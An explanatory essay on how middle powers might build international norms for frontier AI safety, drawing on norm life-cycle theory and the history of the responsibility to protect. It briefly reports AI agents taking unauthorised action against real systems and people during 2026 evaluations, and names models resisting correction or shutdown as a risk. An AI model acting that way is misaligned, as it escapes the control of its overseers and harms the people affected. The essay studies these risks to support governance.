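# How middle powers can build and sustain international norms on frontier AI safety

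## International norms, middle powers and frontier AI

An international norm is a shared standard for how states, companies or other actors should behave. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build these models, nearly all of them in the United States and China, but the models pose risks wherever they are used. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists among those risks help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. Other governments cannot license or tax the developers, but they can try to change what conduct the developers, and the US and Chinese governments that have authority over them, consider acceptable.

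### What a norm is

Most later research on international norms starts from *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), which defines a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Because a norm sets out what is appropriate, actors who break it expect disapproval, while those who keep it expect praise, or no reaction once the behaviour has become routine.

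Nobody can observe a norm directly, so researchers look for governments making excuses for breaking it. In the 1990s the United States kept its landmines in South Korea but repeatedly explained why it needed them. A government that recognised no norm against mines would have had nothing to explain. A norm can therefore exist, and even be strong, while an important state continues to break it, which is why Finnemore and Sikkink measure the norm separately from conduct.

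A law, unlike a norm, binds people and firms within a jurisdiction, and regulators and courts enforce it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is an example. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that ratify it. A technical standard describes a method, such as how to estimate the computing power used to train a model, in enough detail that two people who follow it get comparable results. The same idea can take all of these forms. "Developers should test a dangerous model before they release it" is a norm if governments and developers believe it and criticise those who don't. A parliament can make it law, states can write it into a treaty, and engineers can specify what the test consists of. But a treaty can exist without a norm, because states can ratify it and then ignore it without embarrassment.

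### How norms spread

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages, each with its own actors and its own way of working.

The first stage, emergence, depends on norm entrepreneurs, the people, organisations or states that campaign for a new norm. One example is Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Military commanders at the time treated captured doctors as spoils of war, and Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade them that medical staff and the wounded were neutral. Persuasion is the main tool at this stage because campaigners can rarely force a powerful state to do anything. Campaigners also need an organisation to work from. Some build their own, as Dunant did, while others use a standing body such as the United Nations, whose own agenda then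 shapes the norm.

In the second stage, the norm cascade, states adopt the norm quickly, largely because others have. Governments that joined early, international organisations and campaign networks press the remaining states with praise and shaming, and sometimes with sanctions or rewards. Leaders give way because they want legitimacy at home and abroad, want their state to belong, and want to think well of themselves. After the first Geneva Convention, the Red Cross shifted to this kind of work, helping states teach the new rules to soldiers and recording and publicising violations.

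The last stage is internalization, when actors follow the norm as a matter of course. By then, professional training and bureaucratic habit are the main reasons they comply. For example, hardly anyone still debates whether medics should have immunity in war.

The spread of women's suffrage shows how the pace changes between the stages. Twenty states had adopted it by 1930, 82 years after the Seneca Falls convention, all under strong pressure from suffrage movements at home. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years, many without such pressure. The first adopters were New Zealand, Australia and Finland, and Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later. That is encouraging for smaller states, at least where a country can adopt the norm on its own territory without waiting for others.

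The tipping point between emergence and cascade is the level of support at which a cascade begins. Finnemore and Sikkink put it at roughly a third of all states. Twenty states was about a third in 1930. Sixty states, again about a third, supported a ban on anti-personnel mines by May 1997, and about twice as many backed the treaty that December. They offer the figure as a tentative hypothesis and concede that nobody had a theory of why norms tip or a way to predict when.

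It adds a further condition, which is the more important one for AI. Some "critical states" must join, meaning those without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. France and Britain were critical to a mine ban because they made mines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. Not every critical state has to join, since the mine norm cascaded even though the United States stayed out of the treaty.

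### Norms that stall or go backwards

The obvious criticism of this scheme is that it describes norms moving in only one direction. Crowley-Vigneau, Baykov and Wohlforth (2023) place it among the "initial models" of the 1990s, and research has since moved beyond it. Finnemore and Sikkink do acknowledge that many norms never reach a tipping point. They give the example of temperance, which never reached critical mass despite a powerful international campaign and the support of many people who also promoted women's suffrage.

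Governments can also keep endorsing a norm while narrowing what it covers. In 2001 almost every government condemned torture, and most people would have said the norm had been settled for decades. The US government never rejected it, but in 2002 lawyers at the Justice Department defined torture so narrowly that interrogators could use waterboarding. Researchers now focus much of their attention on contestation (open dispute over whether a norm is right or when it applies) and backlash (organised resistance that tries to reverse a norm already gaining ground).

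A narrower problem with the one-third figure is that it comes only from campaigns that succeeded. Norms that tipped seldom did so with less support than that, but the figure can't be used to estimate how likely a norm is to tip once it reaches a third. Sixty-odd endorsements may be necessary for a cascade and still be far from enough.

### Who counts as a middle power

Political scientists have never agreed on what a middle power is. Schwab and colleagues recount that definitions have drawn on economic and military capability, regional influence, conduct in multilateral bodies, and whether a government calls itself one. The term regained political prominence in 2026, when Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, told the Davos meeting that middle powers should stand up and define a better world order. Emerson (2026) reports that Europe received the speech very favourably.

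Writers on AI mostly define middle powers by their distance from the two leading countries, the United States and China. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) typically describes them as countries that cannot compete with those two in AI but still aim to influence how the world develops, uses and governs it. Schwab and colleagues offer a more testable definition, in which an "AI middle power" hosts no frontier developer but has some leverage over how companies deploy models, through its market, regional influence or rules. They set the frontier threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, the figure a 2025 California law uses to define a "frontier model". According to published estimates, no developer headquartered in any of their twenty jurisdictions had trained a model above that threshold by 30 July 2026, though France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere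 are the borderline cases.

That definition does not depend on wealth, so it includes Kenya, Nigeria and Peru as well as Germany and Japan. Britain fits less clearly because Google DeepMind is based in London, though an American company owns it.

Sources disagree most about whether to count the European Union as a middle power. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a Brussels research centre, names Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore as middle powers and treats the EU as a separate actor that should form a partnership with them. Tran's *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) also sets the EU apart, as a third model of governance beside the American and Chinese ones. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) groups Europe with Japan and South Korea as middle powers. Journalists tend to list member states individually, as Goldman does with France and Germany in *Cohere's European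 push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (2026). Schwab and colleagues include France and Germany in their sample as well as the EU, whose own rules make up the twentieth entry.

The EU acts as a single regulator, with one AI law for a very large market. But it counts as 27 states in a tally of endorsements at the United Nations, which is more than a third of the number needed to reach the tipping point.

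The definitions overlap only in describing a middle power as a country that has diplomatic, economic or technical influence but cannot impose outcomes alone. In AI, the term usually means an advanced or large economy other than the United States and China.

### The candidate norms

Five standards of conduct recur in proposals for frontier AI safety.

- Testing before release. The developer finds out whether a model can, say, help someone make a pathogen or break into a network, and does so before the public gets access.
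- Published risk thresholds. The developer announces in advance what test result would make it hold a model back or add safeguards, so that outsiders can later compare the promise with the conduct.
- Incident reporting. Someone has to tell an authority when a model causes serious harm. Schwab and colleagues take their threshold from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious violations of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. A stricter version would include near misses.
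- Independent checks. A body other than the developer runs the tests, or verifies what the developer says about them.
- Human ability to intervene. People can correct, pause or shut down a model while it is working, and the model does not resist.

Finnemore and Sikkink report claims that clear, specific norms spread more readily than vague ones, and that a new norm benefits from fitting well with an existing one. They also report that norms against bodily harm to innocent people do particularly well when the causal chain leading to the victim is short.

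Tran compares AI oversight with the regulation of medicines, where authorities never insisted on understanding exactly how a drug worked. They required clinical trials, phased approval and monitoring after sale. The strength of the comparison is that testing and incident reporting place roughly the same requirements on AI developers.

It is more doubtful whether frontier AI norms are clear. A developer can comply with a simple rule like "test before release" by running one weak test, and a developer that writes its own risk threshold can set it high.

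The causal chain from frontier AI to harm is the weakest point. A single photograph can show a landmine and the person who stepped on it. The worst harms that people fear from frontier AI have mostly not happened, and many would first require a decision by a user. But evidence is accumulating. In July 2026, two frontier developers and Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, published accounts of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. According to Schwab and colleagues, the institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

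AI also differs from the older cases because companies build it, whereas armies belong to states. A government that accepted the mine ban could order its own soldiers to comply. According to *Research and Development*, a page of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, industry produced over 90% of notable models in 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basics such as size and training time for several of their most resource-intensive systems. A norm therefore has to influence developers as well as their governments, and outsiders need enough information to notice a breach before they can shame anyone for it. Few governments have tried to compel developers. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU with a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models.

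### What 65 endorsements would cover

The United Nations has 193 members. A third of that is 64.3, so a norm needs 65 states to pass the rough tipping point.

Suppose the campaign for testing before release goes very well and 65 states endorse it. They are the eighteen UN members in Schwab and colleagues' sample (among them Britain, Japan, India, Brazil, France and Germany), the other 25 EU states, and 22 more from Africa, Asia and Latin America. None of the eighteen hosts a developer above the 10²⁶ threshold, and the other 47 host none of the frontier firms that CERRE lists, which are all American or Chinese except Mistral.

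Computing power is similarly distributed. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China, with the remaining 18% spread over the rest of the world. The table shows how much computing power different groups of endorsing states could have on their territory.

| States that endorse | Share of UN members | Share of AI computing power |
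|---|---|---|
| 65, without the United States or China | 34% | 18% at most |
| All 191 others | 99% | 18% at most |
| 65, including the United States | 34% | 72% to 90% |
| The United States and China alone | 1% | about 82% |

So the first coalition leaves at least 82% of AI chips uncovered, and tripling its size would not change that. Even 18% is a generous estimate of its coverage, because some of those chips are in countries that might not sign and some belong to American companies with data centres abroad. Epoch AI estimates that five US firms owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

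These figures are proxies. The location of chips is an imperfect guide to where frontier training happens, because companies also use a lot of computing power to run finished models for customers. The size of the American lead over China also depends on the measure. On chips it is about seven to one, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the share that Chinese companies own at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. On notable models it is under two to one, with 59 against 35 in 2025 by Stanford HAI's count. "Notable" is a looser test than "frontier" (South Korea had eight notable models that year, according to its science ministry), but Brookings describes China's freely downloadable models as near-frontier. A norm that left China out would therefore miss developers close behind the leaders.

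Endorsement by the 65 would have some value. A Californian developer might test its models more carefully to sell them in Europe, but that pressure would come from the size of the European market and what its governments are willing to withhold, and little of it from the number of signatures.

### When the critical states are rivals

The United States and China are therefore the critical states for frontier AI by Finnemore and Sikkink's test. The mine ban worked without the United States, but a norm on frontier AI seems unlikely to, because the United States has 72% of the computing power.

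The two also compete in the activity that the norm would restrain. CERRE describes both governments as increasingly seeing themselves in a two-player race for dominance in AI, and finds that Washington wants international cooperation on AI to follow American priorities, which are driven by the rivalry with China. A government that makes its own developers wait for test results may fall behind if the other does not, so each has a reason to let the other go first. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) accepts that a push for global guardrails during Britain's presidency of the G20, the forum of large economies, needs the support of both governments.

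Rivalry also weakens the pressures that drive the cascade. Shame and praise work on a government that cares what the group thinks of it, and there may soon be two groups. In July 2026 China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. In August, according to Brookings, Reuters reported on a draft letter from the US State Department about Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. Under the draft, partners could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. Reuters could not establish whether Washington would send the letter. If the draft became policy, a middle power that brought a safety norm to one side's organisation might make the other side less willing to accept it.

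Tran sees an opportunity for middle powers in the same situation: because the two powers cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or commitments, a technically capable state with ties to both could mediate between them and certify what each has done. Its influence would not depend on how many other states have signed. So far the role is largely a proposal. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for projects that closed in October 2026, offered about $10 million for work on what such countries could do, including as neutral verifiers of agreements.

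## The responsibility to protect, from Canadian commission to UN commitment

Middle powers were trying to set standards for great powers long before AI. In 2000 Canada took up the question of what other states should do when a government massacres its own people. It could not settle the matter itself, because only the UN Security Council can authorise such force, and the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each hold a veto there. By 2005 every UN member had endorsed the responsibility to protect (R2P), a principle named by a Canadian-sponsored commission. Under R2P, states must protect their populations from mass atrocities, and other states must act when they fail to.

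### Rwanda, Srebrenica and Kosovo

In 1994 extremists in and around Rwanda's government organised the killing of hundreds of thousands of people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. UN officials and some permanent members of the Security Council knew that people connected to the government were planning genocide, according to the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty's *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001). UN troops were already in the country, but the Council refused to act. The following year Bosnian Serb forces murdered thousands of civilians who had sought shelter in Srebrenica, a UN "safe area".

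Kosovo raised the opposite problem in 1999, when NATO, the American-led military alliance, bombed Yugoslavia without the Council's approval to stop abuses against Kosovo's Albanian population. NATO's members claimed a legal justification but hardly argued for it. Their defenders argued that waiting could have led to atrocities like those in Bosnia.

Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, put the dilemma to member states in September 1999 and again in 2000. If humanitarian intervention was an unacceptable assault on sovereignty, he asked, "how should we respond to a Rwanda, to a Srebrenica"? The French politician Bernard Kouchner had promoted one answer, a "right to intervene", since the 1980s, but it had little chance of general agreement. Thakur (2024) argues in *Reflections on R2P as a New Normative Settling Point* that former colonies were hostile to it because they had experienced European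 powers using humanitarian language to justify force. Thakur adds that Nazi Germany had justified its expansion as necessary to protect ethnic Germans in Czechoslovakia and Poland.

### An independent commission

Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, launched the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty in September 2000 and gave it about a year. According to the commission's *Background*, its model was the Brundtland Commission of the 1980s, which had reconciled economic development with environmental protection under the phrase "sustainable development". Canada hoped the new commission could do the same for intervention and sovereignty.

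Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, and Mohamed Sahnoun, an Algerian diplomat, co-chaired the commission. Five of the twelve commissioners, including Thakur, came from Africa, Asia or Latin America. The others included a Russian parliamentarian, a former US congressman and a German general who had helped manage NATO's part in the Kosovo crisis. Between January and July 2001, the commission held eleven consultations in cities including Maputo, Cairo, New Delhi, Beijing and St Petersburg. Canada funded the work with several foundations, Switzerland and Britain, and the Canadian foreign ministry housed a secretariat that also lobbied other governments.

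Most research on R2P begins after the commission finished its work. Madokoro (2018), in *International commissions as norm entrepreneurs*, examines how the commissioners created the idea and argues that such commissions are norm entrepreneurs too. Madokoro calls what they produced a "normative idea" rather than a "norm candidate", because the second term suggests that the idea is bound to become a norm. This caution is sensible, since many commissions have coined phrases that nobody adopted.

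Canada would have been poorly placed to write the doctrine itself, since its aircraft had taken part in the bombing of Yugoslavia. An independent body with an Algerian co-chair could hear objections in Cairo and Beijing without having to defend that record. In *Building a Norm*, Luck (2010) draws on his experience as the UN's special adviser on R2P to describe a drawback of this independence. The commissioners had negotiated only with one another, and no intergovernmental body had debated their proposals, so few governments felt any ownership of them when they reached the UN.

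### From a right to a responsibility

In *The Birth of R2P*, Evans (2026) recalls suggesting the phrase "responsibility to protect" in opening remarks at the commission's first meeting, before anyone had discussed what the report would contain. The other commissioners were incredulous, but the phrase became the report's title and its argument.

The commission objected to the phrase "right to intervene" for three reasons. The phrase focused attention on the claims of the states that might intervene rather than on the people who needed help. It covered only the intervention itself, leaving out prevention and rebuilding. It also biased the debate, since anyone who opposed a "humanitarian" intervention looked anti-humanitarian.

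The responsibility to protect rested on a different account of sovereignty. In the 1990s, Francis Deng, a Sudanese diplomat, and colleagues at the Brookings Institution had argued that a government's authority over its territory carries a duty to protect the people who live there. The commission adopted that idea and added that if a state cannot or will not protect its people, or is itself killing them, the duty passes to other states. According to Evans, Deng's work had not addressed that step.

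The new wording changed who could agree. An African or Asian government that accepted the old wording conceded to stronger states a claim over its own territory. Now its first commitment was to its own population, which was hard to refuse. The commission reported that nobody in the consultations had claimed that a state may do whatever it wants to its people. The duties also began with prevention and help for struggling states, which poorer governments had reason to want. Relief organisations had strongly objected to anyone calling a military action "humanitarian", and the commission stopped doing so.

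The commissioners admitted that the new wording did not settle who could send troops. The co-chairs still described their subject as the "right of humanitarian intervention" in the first sentence of the foreword, and Luck reports that many diplomats from developing countries saw the report as a more attractive façade for the old doctrine.

The commission's hardest question was what should happen if a veto blocked the Security Council. Evans and the former congressman Lee Hamilton argued over it in a private room near the end of the last meeting and reached a compromise. The text warned the Council that if it failed to act in an extreme case, concerned states "may not rule out other means" and the UN's credibility might suffer, but it did not approve action without the Council's authorisation.

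### The African Union's own rule

African governments had already accepted a "right to intervene", the wording that the commission later rejected. In July 2000, two months before Axworthy launched the commission, they adopted the founding charter of the African Union, which replaced the Organization of African Unity. Article 4(h) establishes "the right of the Union to intervene in a Member State" in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. Luck (2009) points out in *Sovereignty, Choice, and the Responsibility to Protect* that this right belongs to the Union rather than to any single state or ad hoc group, and that the Union's assembly has to decide on each use of it.

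Most of these governments ruled former colonies, but they accepted a right to intervene when other African governments would decide how to use it. The wording therefore cannot have been the only problem, and much of their objection to the doctrine of the 1990s seems to have been about who would intervene.

The West African regional organisation, ECOWAS, had intervened in Liberia and Sierra Leone, and Canada's commission cited both operations as evidence that a principle was emerging. The commission supplied the name and a detailed proposal, but the African Union's member governments made the first formal commitment.

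### Four years of negotiation

The commission published its report in December 2001, three months after the attacks of 11 September, when most governments were preoccupied with terrorism. In 2002 Canada tried and failed to get a technical resolution on R2P through the UN General Assembly. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 gave weaker states another reason to distrust any doctrine that permitted force.

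R2P survived because Annan appointed a High-level Panel that year to prepare proposals for a world summit in 2005, and made Evans one of its sixteen members. The panel endorsed R2P in 2004. Evans thinks Qian Qichen, a former Chinese foreign minister, was the member who mattered most. Qian's aides were visibly worried by the text and kept touching his sleeve, but he stayed silent when the panel tested for consensus, and the others took this as assent. Evans believes Qian probably meant to assent, but has never been sure he was paying attention.

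Annan recommended R2P to the summit in March 2005, and governments began negotiating the text themselves in April. Egypt's ambassador objected that R2P "would allow the strong to judge the weak". In June the foreign ministers of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, noted its resemblance to humanitarian intervention. Russia maintained throughout that the UN Charter needed no revision or reinterpretation, while China wanted the Security Council to judge each case separately. John Bolton, the US ambassador, wrote to the other members on 30 August that the United States accepted no legal obligation to intervene anywhere. *Constructing the Responsibility to Protect* (Pollentine, 2012) traces the text through its drafts and draws on interviews with people who worked on it.

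Canada's prime minister, Paul Martin, personally sought support from the leaders of wavering countries, notably India, and Australia's ambassador, John Dauth, worked on the negotiations in New York. The African Union's *The Common African Position on the Proposed Reform of the United Nations* (2005) gave African governments a joint reply to the High-level Panel six months before the summit. Evans gives most credit to the sub-Saharan states, led by South Africa, which told other developing countries that indifference to atrocities was a worse sin than intervention. Evans co-chaired the commission, so he is not a neutral witness, but he has little reason to exaggerate the part others played, and Luck also calls African support critical.

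The proposals on force changed a good deal between the commission and the summit.

| | Commission, 2001 | High-level Panel, 2004 | World Summit, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that can justify force | Large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing, including through state neglect or collapse | Genocide and other large-scale killing, ethnic cleansing, serious violations of humanitarian law | Genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing, crimes against humanity |
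| Authority for force | Security Council first; if it fails, recourse to the General Assembly or a regional body | Security Council only | Security Council, case by case |
| Tests before using force | Right intention, last resort, proportional means, reasonable prospects | Five similar tests | None |
| Use of the veto | Permanent members hold back unless their vital interests are at stake | Permanent members pledge not to use it in cases of genocide or large-scale abuses | No limit |

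The United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* reproduces the final text. Under paragraph 138 of the summit's Outcome Document, each state is responsible for protecting its population from the four crimes and from incitement to them. The leaders declared, "We accept that responsibility and will act in accordance with it."

Paragraph 139 sets out what other states should do, in more guarded language. They should first use diplomatic, humanitarian and other peaceful means. If those are inadequate and a government is "manifestly" failing to protect its population, the leaders are "prepared" to take collective action through the Security Council. Both paragraphs are a political commitment based on legal obligations that states already had. Evans approves of the substance but calls the drafting an "almost impenetrable dog's breakfast".

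### What the concessions bought

Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, proposed the list of crimes. Jean Ping, the Gabonese diplomat who presided over the General Assembly during the talks, later called it the breakthrough, according to Luck. The commission's terms had been looser. Its foreword mentioned starvation, and its threshold for force covered deaths from state neglect. A powerful state could have used those terms to justify intervention in many situations. Genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity were already crimes in international law, acts of ethnic cleansing usually fell under one of them, and no government claimed a right to commit any of them. A closed list therefore reassured states that feared another Iraq, but it also excluded most cases of famine and natural disaster. When Myanmar's government obstructed foreign aid after a cyclone in 2008, Luck held that R2P did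 not apply.

Giving the Security Council exclusive authority satisfied governments with opposite worries. Small states gained some protection against another intervention like Kosovo, while China and Russia kept a veto over every operation. But it also returned the decision to the body that had refused to act in Rwanda. Pollentine concludes that negotiators chose the Council because they saw no other way to reach agreement, and that they did not expect it to respond better than before.

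Few of the permanent members supported the tests for using force. China doubted that anyone could write general criteria for crises with such different causes, and Russia would accept them only if they neither restricted the Council nor pushed it to act. The United States wanted to keep its freedom to choose. Negotiators secured the consent of all five permanent members, whose votes any military action would need, by dropping the tests and the limits on the veto. They also removed the passages that had led critics to read the commission's report as a manual for intervention. Evans considers the tests the most important loss. Without them, governments had no agreed way to judge whether a war fought in R2P's name was justified or had gone too far.

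"Case-by-case" was an easier concession because it suited both the United States, which did not want an atrocity to automatically oblige it to send troops, and China, which did not want an intervention to set a binding precedent.

Some supporters called the result "R2P-lite". Luck rejects the label and points to what the negotiators added. The commission had written mainly of a state's duty to its citizens, but the summit text covers "populations", which matters when a government persecutes people whose citizenship it denies. The negotiators also added a ban on incitement and the leaders' explicit support for a UN early-warning capability. The 2005 text is at least as strong as the commission's report on what a state owes the people on its own territory, but it is clearly weaker on what other states must do for them.

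### A cascade or a consensus on words

If we simply count states, R2P passed the tipping point of one third in a single day in September 2005, when all 191 UN members endorsed the Outcome Document.

Luck tested Finnemore and Sikkink's life-cycle model against this history and found that it described the first stage well but the later stages poorly. R2P had prominent entrepreneurs, who worked from the commission and then the UN. But opponents organised as R2P gained famous supporters, and governments adopted a different idea from the one the entrepreneurs had proposed. The model follows a single norm as it spreads, whereas R2P had to change in order to spread. R2P also did not gain momentum after the summit, and Luck judged that support among member states was falling by early 2008.

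Pollentine goes further, calling the agreement "more cosmetic than transformational" and arguing that it owed more to the design of the negotiations than to any growing acceptance of R2P. R2P was one item in an enormous package of UN reforms, and a quarrel over enlarging the Security Council took up much of the diplomats' attention in June and July. The final text crossed none of China's red lines.

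That may give the negotiators too little credit. Governments could not agree on disarmament and non-proliferation and dropped both from the same document, so a determined group of objectors could probably have had R2P removed as well. R2P stayed in, which is evidence that governments did assent to the wording. But in a cascade, states follow others that have already begun to live by a norm. The closest thing to that in 2005 was the pressure African governments put on other developing countries, which came during the bargaining over a single text.

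The critical states for this norm were those with vetoes and those with armed forces that could reach a distant crisis. They accepted a text that left them almost as free as before to do nothing. Many weaker states were content with it for a different reason. When Luck began work at the UN in 2008, several leading diplomats from developing countries told him that they had "killed" or "buried" R2P at the summit. They meant that they had stopped it from becoming a licence for unilateral military intervention, and they were reading paragraph 139 correctly.

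## The responsibility to protect after the Libya intervention

When governments left the 2005 summit, they had committed themselves to R2P in two paragraphs but had not worked out who would do what. Ban Ki-moon, Annan's successor as UN secretary-general, published a plan in January 2009, which Luck helped to write. It divided R2P into three pillars:

- Pillar one is each state's responsibility to protect its own population from the four crimes.
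- Pillar two is the responsibility of other states to help it do so.
- Pillar three is the responsibility of other states to respond together through the UN, by force in the last resort, when a government manifestly fails to protect its people.

Ban set no sequence for the pillars and ranked none above the others. The General Assembly debated the plan that year and agreed, without a vote, to keep considering the subject. The three pillars made R2P easier to explain, but also made it easier for a government to support one part and resist another.

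### From protecting civilians to removing Gaddafi

In February 2011 Libyan security forces fired on people demonstrating against Muammar Gaddafi, who had ruled the country since 1969. The Security Council unanimously imposed an arms embargo and referred Libya to the International Criminal Court. By mid-March the protests had become an armed revolt, Gaddafi's troops were approaching the rebel city of Benghazi, and the Arab League had asked the Council for a no-fly zone.

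On 17 March the Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. The resolution authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, short of occupying the country. Stefan (2017), in *On Non-Western Norm Shapers*, describes the Libyan crisis as the first in which the Council invoked R2P under Chapter VII, the part of the UN Charter that allows coercion. Even so, the wording was cautious, mentioning only the Libyan authorities' own responsibility to protect the population.

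American, British and French aircraft began bombing two days later and stopped the advance on Benghazi. If the campaign had ended there, it would probably have caused little argument. But the resolution had no end date and no definition of success, so the governments doing the bombing decided for themselves when civilians were safe. In April Barack Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy wrote in a joint article that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force. They added that they could not imagine a future for Libya with Gaddafi in power, and if civilians could never be safe under him, protecting them meant defeating him.

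NATO, which had taken command of the operation, increasingly acted as though it accepted that reasoning. When the African Union proposed a truce and a negotiated transition, Gaddafi accepted, the rebels refused because he would have stayed in power for the time being, and the bombing continued. According to Stefan, the BRICS governments later complained that the intervening states had rejected potentially serious ceasefire offers, attacked places of no obvious military significance and ignored the arms embargo. France acknowledged in June that it had dropped weapons to the rebels. It could argue that this was legal because Resolution 1973 authorised protection "notwithstanding" the embargo. In October NATO aircraft hit a convoy in which Gaddafi was fleeing Sirte, and rebels caught and killed him. NATO ended its operation eleven days later.

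Defenders of the campaign could reply that Gaddafi had declared a ceasefire in March and broken it, and that his troops kept shelling Misrata. Civilians might well have remained in danger if he had stayed in power. But the Security Council had not voted to remove him, and the five states that abstained had reason to think they were allowing a more limited operation.

### Deadlock over Syria

Syria's government was by then killing protesters too. On 4 October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a European draft resolution that condemned the crackdown and raised the possibility of sanctions. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, told the Council that it could not consider Syria separately from the Libyan experience. Brazil, India, Lebanon and South Africa abstained. In February 2012 the sponsors of a second draft stated in the text that it authorised no military action. India and South Africa voted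 for it, but Russia and China vetoed it too.

It is hard to say how much of this was caused by the Libya intervention. Russia armed the Syrian government and kept a naval base on the Syrian coast, so it might have used its veto anyway. The October abstentions are better evidence of the intervention's effect, because Brazil, India and South Africa had no comparable stake in the survival of Bashar al-Assad, Syria's president. India and South Africa also voted in favor once a draft ruled out force, which suggests that force was a large part of their concern.

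The Libya intervention also weakened support for the responsibility to protect among the states that intervened. Michael Ignatieff, a member of the Canadian-sponsored commission, judged that the operation convinced Western politicians and voters that protecting foreign civilians had unmanageable consequences (cited in Jarvis 2025, *Failure through Consensus Building*).

### Brazil's attempt at a repair

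Brazil, which held an elected seat on the Security Council in 2011, tried to preserve the responsibility to protect by regulating its use. In September President Dilma Rousseff told the General Assembly that governments talked a great deal about the responsibility to protect and very little about responsibility in protecting. In November her government circulated a written proposal called "responsibility while protecting". Homan (2012) traces the proposal to criticism of how NATO carried out the Libyan operation.

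Stefan stresses that Brazil meant its proposal to complement R2P rather than replace it. States would have to exhaust peaceful means first, use force only with UN authorisation and within the mandate, and avoid doing more harm than they prevented. The Council would monitor the operation as it happened, and the states carrying it out would have to account for their conduct.

Several of these principles repeated the tests the commission had suggested in 2001. Monitoring addressed the problems in Libya more directly, because they arose after the vote to authorise force. By then, tests for authorising force could do little to restrain the governments that already had authorisation.

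The proposal's one serious weakness was its insistence on applying the three pillars in strict order. Critics objected that a government could kill many people while other states worked through the first two, and Brazil later softened its position. The proposal also had few likely supporters among the permanent members. The Western powers that had run the Libyan campaign had little reason to want other Council members supervising their air operations, and Russia and China could already block any operation with a veto.

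Brazil soon stopped promoting the idea. Stefan, who interviewed Brazilian diplomats and officials from other UN missions in New York, attributes both the initiative and the retreat largely to circumstances that first favoured Brazil and then turned against it. Brazil's Council seat expired at the end of 2011, weeks after it circulated the proposal. Antonio Patriota, the foreign minister most closely associated with the idea, left that post in August 2013. Jarvis adds that many developing countries doubted the permanent members would ever seriously discuss limits on force. So a middle power produced a workable draft, but the draft's influence depended on a temporary seat and a minister's personal commitment.

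Stefan calls the retreat only "apparent", because Brazil later joined other states in trying to establish R2P more firmly at the UN. But in the General Assembly's 2019 debate, Brazil did not mention responsibility while protecting. It instead asked for a clear distinction between prevention and response, and recommended mediation, negotiation and efforts to counter incitement.

### Contesting validity and contesting application

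Governments had been arguing about R2P since Libya, but argument does not always damage a norm. In *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020), the political scientists Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann distinguish two kinds of dispute. A government contests a norm's validity when it questions whether the norm is right at all, for example by holding that sovereignty forbids any outside response to atrocities. It contests the norm's application when it questions how to carry the norm out, for example by accepting the responsibility to protect but arguing that NATO exceeded its mandate.

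Disputes about application can help a norm, since governments that argue over how to meet a responsibility have accepted that they have one, and may come to agree on how to interpret it. According to Gallagher (2025), in *Farewell the Responsibility to Protect*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann find that R2P's validity remains high and that disputes over its application have done limited harm. They also warn that a permanent dispute over something as central as the use of force would weaken R2P over time.

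Recorded votes allow a rough check.

| Vote | Question | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council, March 2011 | Force to protect civilians in Libya | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Security Council, October 2011 | Condemning Syria's crackdown | 9 | 2 (vetoes) | 4 |
| Security Council, February 2012 | Backing an Arab League plan for Syria | 13 | 2 (vetoes) | 0 |
| General Assembly, May 2021 | Putting R2P on the annual agenda | 115 | 15 | 28 |

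In the three Security Council votes, the states that abstained or used their vetoes objected to how the Council might apply the responsibility to protect in a particular country, and none of them defended a government's right to massacre its people.

The General Assembly's vote comes closer to testing the norm's validity, because the resolution dealt with R2P in general rather than a particular crisis. Sixty per cent of UN members voted for it. The fifteen opponents included Russia, China, Syria, North Korea and Cuba, but also Egypt and Indonesia. Not all of them rejected the whole norm. Indonesia, for example, said that it supported the 2005 commitment but saw no need for a permanent agenda item.

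The 115 votes in favour in 2021 are hard to compare with the unanimous endorsement of 2005. In 2005 R2P was part of a larger package, while in 2021 a government could vote against it without losing anything else. The 2021 result is also weak evidence of governments' views on using force, because a government could approve of an annual debate and still oppose every intervention.

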